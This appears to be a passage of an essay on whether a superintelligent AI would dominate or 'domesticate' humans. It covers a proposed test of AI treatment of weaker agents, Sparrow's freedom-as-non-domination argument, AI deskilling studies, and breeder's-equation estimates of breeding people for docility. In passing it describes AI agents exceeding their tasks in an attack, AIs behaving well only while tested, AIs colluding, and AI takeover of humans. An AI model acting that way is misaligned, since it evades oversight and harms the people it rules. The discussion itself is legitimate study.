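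In the main example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, and it has no rules about how to treat the others. It might free the cleaning robot, shut the pet out of a room, or use the toy to block sunlight. If its own battery is low, it has to weigh the risk of helping. Testers ask it to justify what it did.

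An earlier version of the test, in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025), had a pass mark. To pass, an AI had to score well above 0.5 for control, for using others and for protecting itself, while its score for care only had to fall between two limits. An AI that controlled others very little would therefore fail. The paper claims that an AI that passed would avoid "domesticating" humans, but nothing in the pass mark requires this. The conference version drops the pass mark and replaces the score for self-protection with the one for ethical reasoning. Its scores are meant to help people choose between AI systems for a particular job.

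Neither version reports an experiment or explains how testers should turn behaviour into scores. Shutting the pet out of a room could be pointless control or a way to stop it from falling down the stairs. The score for ethical reasoning is also hard to interpret, since an AI can reason well about harm and then cause it anyway. Many of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face recognized that they were going beyond their task, but few stopped.

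*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), from a different project, describes the closest thing to a trial, a simulation in which four AI agents draw on a shared resource for twelve rounds. The researchers tested eleven language models. Giving one agent a dominant position, through the order of turns or the right to extract more, reduced the survival rate by 64.9% on average compared with games among equals. The agents could not punish one another or form coalitions, as people who share a fishery or a pasture often do. All four agents in a game also ran on the same model, so the dominant one was more powerful than the others but no more intelligent.

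*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models that differ in ability. A more capable model deferred less to its partner when the researchers told it that it was senior, even if the partner might have had useful information. An AI that stopped listening to weaker agents might not notice when it was harming them, though ignoring their advice is not itself mistreatment.

Even a well-run Shepherd Test might predict little about how an AI would treat people. Kindness to one weaker species doesn't guarantee kindness to another, since a family can pamper its dog and eat pigs. An AI that left a toy robot uncharged might have understood that the toy had no feelings and couldn't be harmed. Developers also train their models specifically in how to treat people. And an AI that recognized the test could behave well until it was over, like the display type in Lo and Zhao's model.

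Bad results might be more informative than good ones. If an AI exploited weaker agents that it believed could suffer, developers would have a strong reason not to give it power over people. Good behaviour would be more convincing if it continued when kindness took real effort and the AI had no reason to think anyone was watching.

### Why a kind owner might still be a master

*Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak welcomed the idea in 2015 and said that people would want to be "the family pet". The philosopher Robert Sparrow replied to Minsky in 2023 that becoming a pet would be a disaster however kind the owner was.

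1. People are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will.
3. Its benevolence might stop it from using this power, but would not remove the power.
4. So people living under a benevolent superintelligence would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that people have a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. This conclusion depends on the further premise that freedom is worth more than the benefits such an AI would bring. In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) compares the decision to boarding a plane. If the best possible outcome were a traumatic hijacking that everybody survived, people could refuse to board without knowing the chance of a crash.

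Step 1 comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who says he outlined the idea as "anti-power" in 1996 and renamed it freedom as non-domination in 1997. It revives an older republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, understands political liberty as independence from arbitrary power. *Digital Domination* (2025) takes its definition from Pettit's 1996 article, in which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices that the other could make.

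Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes. The horse still wears a bridle, and the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In Pettit's view, an easy-going rider does not make the horse any freer.

Power doesn't dominate people who control how others use it. A government interferes when it collects taxes, but citizens in a working democracy can challenge its decisions, vote it out and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Sparrow thinks people would lose this last resort, because nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. It might consult people about everything and follow their advice, but only because it wanted to.

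Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test". Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one of them is much richer. Sparrow expects people under a superintelligence to fail this test because they would try to please the AI for fear that it would turn against them, as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most theorists think domination comes in degrees. On that view, somebody living Jones's cat life would be less dominated than somebody living the fish life, even if the AI could end either arrangement. Even if Sparrow is right that people would be unfree, some could be much less free than others.

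### Is it enough to be left alone?

Many liberals reject step 1. They hold that people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing things. On this view, an AI that never interfered would leave people entirely free, even if it had the power to interfere.

Republicans object that the liberal definition would make a slave with a lenient master free. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that it wouldn't. Carter thinks the definition leads to the same judgements about unfreedom that republicans use to attack it. A slave might be able to insult his master or visit the market, but he probably couldn't insult his master and then visit the market. He has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free man, so he is less free, even when his master leaves him alone.

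Goldwater describes the dispute as one between Carter and Kramer, who treat interference as a matter of probability, and Pettit, who treats freedom as a matter of status. If Carter and Kramer are right, people's freedom under an AI would depend on how likely it was to interfere. Suppose the chance that it turned on people was 1 in 1,000 each year. Someone who lived under the AI for 70 years would have about a 93% chance of never seeing this happen, but humanity would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 years without it. An arrangement meant to last forever would need a far lower risk, or one that fell over time. Sparrow could add that people would have no reliable way to measure the risk.

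*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's answer to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One way out is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their best interests. Contented pets would then count as free. Sparrow would have good reason to resist this concession, because an AI could then make people free just by persuading them that they were well off.

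### Could laws or design limit the AI?

Step 2 would be false if people could control how the AI used its power. Republican theorists usually deal with domination by reforming institutions, for example by narrowing an official's mandate or improving oversight. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such reforms cannot remove power that comes from the gap in ability itself. Central banks can be independent without dominating people partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do, but a legal right to overrule a superintelligence would not help people who were unable to exercise it.

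If a constitution let a human court ban the AI from running a city, the judges would have to find out whether the AI had broken the rules and then remove it, even though it might have predicted the ruling. If most of their evidence came from the AI, they could easily end up approving whatever it did.

Several AIs might hold one another to the constitution. People would then depend on the AIs enforcing it, and those AIs could also interfere with people at will unless they needed human consent for something. Sparrow could accept that this arrangement would reduce domination but deny that it would end domination. If domination comes in degrees, though, a partial check is worth having, especially one that people set up while they can still enforce it.

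Developers might instead try to build an AI that is incapable of wanting to act against human interests. Sparrow accepts that human freedom would require a limit like this, but he doubts that anyone could impose it on a superintelligence, and he isn't sure that something with such limits would count as an agent. Luck is less worried about whether it would be an agent, because most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and we still consider them agents.

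Sparrow's more practical objection is that an AI with a permanently fixed idea of human interests might be mistaken about them, and nobody could correct it. People now living might agree to this risk, but later generations would have to live with the same idea, whether or not they shared it.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence could run the world without taking people's decisions away from them. The paper's analogy is physics, which governs everything people do in minute detail without anyone feeling coerced. Unlike the laws of physics, though, an AI's rules could change in response to what somebody has said or done. The comparison works only if the AI can't change the rules at will, and Sparrow thinks nobody could impose that limit.

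### God and parents

Luck accepts for the sake of argument that people would be unfree, but questions whether they should want to be completely free. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies to God as well as to AI. God could interfere in human choices, and people could neither overthrow God nor meet God as an equal. If that is enough to make a ruler unwelcome, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who hopes that God does exist must reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

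The comparison won't persuade people who dislike the idea of a divine ruler. God is also perfectly good by definition in this comparison, but people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

He also imagines two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilization that might threaten its luxury. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI prevents the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though this AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while a good ruler can still interfere when it is right to do so.

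A republican could reply that preventing an attack doesn't require a master. Police officers can stop murders without dominating anyone, as long as citizens control the police. That answer works when a few people want to do something terrible, but in Luck's story all of humanity does, so the people who control the police are the ones who need stopping. The story therefore supports some outside check on humanity as a whole, but it gives much less support to an AI that could also interfere in a person's choice of job or spouse.

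Luck's everyday example is parenting. Gheaus (2021), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, argues that parents as we know them dominate their children, since they have extraordinary power and must meet only low standards to keep it. In her view, removing this domination completely would sacrifice too much of value, because children would lose some of the care they need and the intimacy they share with their parents. She concludes that societies should probably reduce the domination of children as far as they can. If some domination is acceptable in a good family, it might also be acceptable under a good AI.

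Sparrow can point out that children grow up. A parent's power is easier to justify because it prepares children to live without it, but humans in a superintelligence's care might never catch up with it. Parents also answer to courts, teachers and relatives, who can remove a child from a cruel home. Luck notes that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, and he doesn't claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself.

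Gheaus's remedy for parental power may be more useful here than the comparison between children and people under AI. In Justice Everywhere's *A puzzle of liberal childrearing*, she describes parental power as unequal, unchosen and almost impossible to escape, and she wants every child to have close, long-term relationships with several carers. The equivalent for people under AI would be several AIs with separate owners and training, any of which could notice if another was mistreating people. This would work only if the AIs did not collude.

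### Better a happy pet than dead?

Another reply is to accept all four steps but deny that being a pet would be so bad, and to ask which human value forbids it. Evolution can't have given people a specific dislike of belonging to an AI, because none of their ancestors belonged to one. The nearest equivalent was living under a much stronger human. Genghis Khan left many descendants and the people who rebelled against him did not, so evolution may have favoured people who were content to follow a strong leader.

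People may instead learn their values from experience. Nearly everyone starts life in the care of far more powerful beings, and many remember it fondly. Plenty of adults also rely on others for food and shelter, and their lives are still worth living. On this view, if developers can make an AI care enough to keep people as pets but no more than that, people should accept being kept, because the alternatives would be death or living wild on a reserve that the AI still ran.

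The evolutionary part of this reply proves little. People didn't evolve a specific dislike of censorship or prison camps either, yet they object to both once they understand them. Slaves rebelled many times when their chances were poor, which suggests that the wish to be free of a master can outweigh concern for survival. The point about dependence also confuses depending on someone with having a master, which Pettit separates. A pensioner who depends on the state can vote, sue and complain to a newspaper, so dependence alone does not give her a master.

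The comparison with death is harder to answer, and Sparrow doesn't deny this. He allows that people might sometimes be right to accept life as an AI's pets, but he wants them to see the prospect as a threat. He mainly addresses people who can still decide whether to build a superintelligence. They might choose to wait until developers could make one that respected human wishes. Waiting would also carry risks, and someone who thought a long delay made extinction more likely could share Sparrow's view of freedom and still reject his advice.

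## How humans would have to change

People could adapt to life under AI at three different speeds. *Learned dependence* can develop within years, as people stop practising skills because AI does the work for them. *Cultural change* takes generations, because it requires children to grow up without skills or expectations that their grandparents had. *Domestication* is heritable change in a population that lives and breeds under another's control. It usually takes many generations, though strict control over who has children could shorten it to a few.

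Training can tame an animal without domesticating it. People have worked with Asian elephants for thousands of years, but mostly by catching wild ones and training them, and calves don't inherit the training. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* notes that some dolphins and seals seem to understand the signals people give them, although neither has been domesticated. These are typically animals that have spent years with people in research or shows.

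None of the five relationships strictly requires domestication. Removal doesn't require people to change at all. Displacement can begin while workers still have all their skills, but it becomes harder to undo once they have lost them. Herding works better on people who rely on AI for advice, and probably better still on people who grew up with it. A keeper might want people to stay as they are, just as zoos try to stop their gorillas from changing. A ranching AI could hold people for their labour without altering them genetically, as slave owners did. But if it expected to need people for centuries, it might breed them for docility, as farmers have bred cattle.

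### Skills that people stop practising

The best-known evidence of learned dependence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had nearly 28 years' experience on average, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

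The doctors may not have lost any skill, however. Their workload rose from 795 to 1,382 examinations, counting those with and without AI, so they may have been more tired or hurried. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced growths the doctors found did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if they had become worse at looking. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the centres had it, so something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients.

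Studies that followed doctors for longer are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covered three years at one centre and found no decline in performance in examinations without AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

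| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in skill in either group after the AI was removed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, so any harm to their skill may have been temporary. But the Norwegian result is less certain for the inexperienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage and all seven were still learning, which could have hidden some harm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends comparing people's unaided decisions with those they would have made if they had never used AI, a difference that comparing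 doctors with their earlier selves alone cannot show.

There is stronger evidence that AI can hinder learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave randomly chosen people a chatbot for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, these people solved 57% of the last three problems, against 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded weak participants based on early answers that the chatbot could have supplied. When they corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

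How people used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Those who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so more motivated people may have preferred hints. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and people who gave up on fractions after 15 minutes might try harder when a job depends on it.

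Other experiments had similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned a task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and those who had delegated most to the AI did worst. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more AI help when it was cheaper. Their later performance depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked for help. Learned dependence is therefore a risk, but people can use AI often without becoming dependent on it.

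### Skills that the next generation never learns

A society can lose a skill even if nobody who has it gets worse, if new people don't learn it. The surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would struggle with complications because they did not know how to open the abdomen (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, better technology lets surgeons handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

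This is probably good for most patients. But if the machines failed, a hospital would need surgeons who had learned the older method, and those surgeons are retiring. Testing individual surgeons for a decline in skill would not reveal the loss, because the young ones never learned the older method.

Expectations can disappear in the same way. The grandchildren of immigrants often can't speak their grandparents' language, although nobody forbade it and their parents may have understood it. An AI that wanted people to accept its rule could likewise raise children in comfort, as in A. Nobody's caretaker scenario, and wait about a century for everyone who remembered another life to die.

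### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began an experiment to see whether he could domesticate foxes by breeding only the tamest. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. The researchers occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

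Most of the original foxes reacted to a gloved hand with fear or aggression, but their descendants came to seek human contact. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations, although the researchers had selected only for tameness. Such traits, familiar from dogs, were widespread after generation 42. The tame foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, according to *Being a Dog*. Researchers later repeated the experiment with wild-caught rats and again got changes they had not selected for.

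Many domesticated mammals share such traits, along with shorter snouts, smaller teeth and smaller brains. Biologists call this the *domestication syndrome*. One explanation involves the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that helps form pigment, parts of the skull and the glands that release stress hormones. Breeding calm animals might favour those with fewer or slower neural crest cells, which would also change their coats and faces.

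Other biologists doubt this explanation, and some doubt that a single syndrome exists. *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence problematic and notes that researchers measure the syndrome by different traits. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that dogs' coat colour did not predict their cortisol levels, as it might if the traits had a common cause. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* attributes the shared traits to the way domestication disrupts normal reproduction.

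*Human Social Evolution* points out that the foxes' ancestors had already lived in captivity for about 50 years. Some came from Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers kept foxes that had beautiful fur and would breed in captivity. Domesticating a wild animal would therefore take more than six generations. Foxes can also breed at about a year old, whereas six human generations of 28 years each would take 168 years, and 42 would take nearly 1,200.

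The experiment shows that breeding can make a population much tamer if enough of the variation in tameness is heritable. But whatever causes the syndrome, an AI that bred people for docility might also change traits it wanted to preserve, such as the initiative it needed from its workers.

### Would humans make good livestock?

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large plant-eating or omnivorous mammals as candidates for domestication, of which people had domesticated only 14. He proposed six conditions for domestication and argued that failing any one of them was enough to rule a species out.

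| Condition | Animals that fail it | How humans compare |
|---|---|---|
| A diet that is cheap to supply | Lions, which need meat | **Good.** People can live on plants and eat almost anything. |
| Fast growth | Elephants and gorillas, which take about 15 years to mature | **Bad.** People take at least as long and need care throughout. |
| Willingness to breed in captivity | Cheetahs, whose courtship can involve long chases | **Mixed.** People have children in captivity, but late and usually one at a time. |
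| A mild temper | Grizzly bears and zebras | **Mixed.** Most people are peaceful, but they can plan an attack and make weapons. |
| Little tendency to panic | Gazelles, which may batter themselves to death against a fence | **Good.** People seldom bolt blindly, though they may dig a tunnel. |
| A social hierarchy that a keeper can take over | Most antelopes, which defend territories in the breeding season | **Good.** People live in crowded groups and obey leaders they have never met. |

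Slow growth is the clearest obstacle to ranching humans. A cow can have her first calf at two, so a herd could go through nine generations while one child grew up. Breeding in captivity also depends on how captives are treated. The enslaved population of the United States grew through births, but in the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths exceeded births for long periods and owners kept buying more captives.

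People are most like horses or cattle in having hierarchies. Horses and cattle will follow a human in place of a dominant animal, and people already accept orders from employers, officers and governments. But unlike cattle, people also band together to overthrow leaders they resent.

Slow growth alone would disqualify humans from domestication under Diamond's rule, but his conditions describe what farmers with short lives and wooden fences could manage. An AI that expected to exist for millennia might not mind waiting 18 years for a child to grow up, and might not worry much about a human attack. It could also tame each generation afresh, as people have done with elephants. Because humans learn so readily, this would probably be much faster than breeding them to be tame.

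### How quickly breeding could change people

Breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula, known as the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential.

The *response* is how far the average of a trait moves in one generation. The *selection differential* is the difference between the parents' average and the average of their whole generation. *Heritability* is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from inherited differences, and it determines how much of the parents' advantage their children keep.

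Suppose docility has a heritability of 0.4, close to common estimates for personality traits. If only the more docile half of the population has children, those parents are on average about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Their children would then average 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 standard deviations above the previous mean. The table also covers a weak preference for docile parents and selection as strict as Belyaev's, assuming generations of 28 years.

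| Who has children | Selection differential | Shift per generation | Time to shift by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone, with docile people having slightly more | 0.05 | 0.02 | 50 generations, or 1,400 years |
| The more docile half | 0.8 | 0.32 | About 3 generations, or 90 years |
| The most docile 5% of men and 20% of women | About 1.7 | About 0.7 | About 1.5 generations, or 40 years |

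If average docility rose by one standard deviation, the average person would be more docile than 84% of people are today, but 16% of people would still be less docile than today's average. The share of very defiant people, those at least two standard deviations below today's average, would fall even more sharply, from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 740. That might help an AI prevent rebellion, but a population of eight billion would still include more than ten million people that defiant.

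Strict selection would also be hard to hide. If only half of women had children, each mother would need to have about four to keep the population stable. If only a fifth did, each would need to have about ten, unless the AI used artificial wombs.

These figures depend on heritability staying the same and on the AI measuring docility accurately. Heritability estimates from twins can also include genetic effects that parents don't reliably pass on. With a heritability of 0.2, selecting the more docile half would take about 175 years instead of 90. People who wanted children might also learn to fake docility, and the AI would then be selecting for the ability to fake it.

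### Edit, replace or ignore

At the pace Lo and Zhao assume, making the average person one standard deviation more docile would take ninety years, or 90 to 360 AI generations. By then, what the AI wants from people might be quite different.

It might therefore edit human genes instead. *Are we the wolves now?*, a LessWrong post from 2025, suggests that an AI might want people who are more compliant, calmer, physically more efficient or specialized for particular kinds of thinking. Because breeding is slow, the AI could use gene editing, artificial wombs, and eggs or sperm made from ordinary body cells. In the post's scenario, the changes start gradually, with dating advice that favours certain couples and genetic changes whose official purpose is to prevent disease.

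An AI could even produce several generations in a laboratory without waiting for anyone to grow up, by making eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells. But docility cannot be observed in an embryo, so the AI would have to predict it from genes, and thousands of genetic differences probably each have a tiny effect on personality. To test its predictions, the AI would have to raise some of the children, which would bring back much of the delay.

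An AI that could design people to order could probably also build machines to do their work, so it would have little reason to improve humans. This is the replacement objection to ranching. A keeper might still want to alter people, but only if it preferred altered people to the ones it already had. An AI that needed nothing from people and didn't fear them could leave them as they were, perhaps within boundaries.

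Slow breeding makes sense only in the narrow case where an AI wants the same trait for a century and cannot get it faster by teaching, editing or replacing people. Heritable change could still happen without a plan if an AI gave people it found easy to deal with more food, space or permission to have children. A commenter under the LessWrong post thinks modern society already domesticates people by rewarding timidity over aggression. Judging by the equation, a noticeable change could take over a thousand years, even if timid people do have slightly more children.

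Another question in the post is whether breeding would be bad if the resulting people suffered less. They might be healthier and more content than we are. But if an AI had bred them to accept their situation, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the situation was good for them.

### Could people prosper like dogs?

The economist Tyler Cowen offers a more cheerful comparison, between AI and dogs, in *The canine model of AGI*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. Dogs did well by becoming likeable, not by attacking people and taking over. People fed the friendly ones and helped them to breed. Owners now buy dogs toys, clothes and advanced surgery, and many consider the money well spent.

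Cowen's post compares AI to dogs. People recommend the chatbots they like, so those chatbots spread, and a very clever AI might learn that being lovable works better than fighting. Similarly, the futurist John Smart thinks people are domesticating their machines by retiring AIs that don't work well with people, as he writes in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, a collection of essays by him, Vivancos and colleagues. Both ideas hold only if people keep control over which AIs survive, and if the AIs that seem friendly really are.

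If AI became more powerful than people, people would have to make themselves likeable to it, as dogs did with humans. They could start much faster than dogs did, because they can learn what an AI likes without waiting for evolution. But dogs benefited from people's existing tendency to care for helpless young animals, including their own babies. An AI may have no such tendency unless developers give it one. Whether it liked people would then depend mostly on what developers had trained it to value before they lost control of it.

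The life of a dog also has serious drawbacks. There are hundreds of millions of dogs, far more than there are wolves, but most live on the streets or roam freely, and many survive on scraps. Owners commonly have pet dogs neutered, and people often put down dogs that bite. Cowen mentions both practices but still counts dogs as a success because their numbers grew. A person who wanted children, or who tended to argue with the AI, might disagree.

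People would also face competition. Someone who wants an affectionate companion can't easily build one better than a dog, but an AI might, as Soares feared, build something it liked better than a human. Being likeable would best protect people if the AI cared about these particular people and their descendants, as owners care about the dog they already have.

### How much could people undo?

Learned dependence is the easiest change to reverse. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill somebody once had, so the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Hospitals, for example, could have doctors regularly work without AI. Software can help too. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an AI when feedback made them reflect on how they were using it.

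Many people want to keep their skills. In a US survey, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that relying too much on AI would erode their skills (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). New York City has barred about 600,000 pupils, up to eighth grade, from using AI, according to Nautilus' *Mere Minutes With AI Causes a Sharp Drop in Persistence*. But such measures take time and money, and a hospital or country that practises without AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Liu and colleagues also warn that the loss of persistence could build up over years and be hard to reverse by the time anyone notices.

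Cultural losses take longer to repair because somebody has to teach the skill again. Hebrew became an everyday language again after many centuries, but it had a large literature and many people could already read it. Learning to run a power grid by hand from old manuals would be harder, especially during a blackout. A country could keep some engineers, farmers and doctors in regular practice without AI, much as it keeps an army in peacetime. They could train others if people needed to manage without it.

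Heritable change would be the hardest to undo. Dingoes descend from domesticated dogs, and after more than 3,000 years in the Australian wild they have not turned back into wolves. In principle, people could reverse a shift towards docility as fast as the AI had produced it, since the breeder's equation applies to selection in either direction. But they would first have to regain control over their reproduction, which people bred for docility would be unlikely to attempt.
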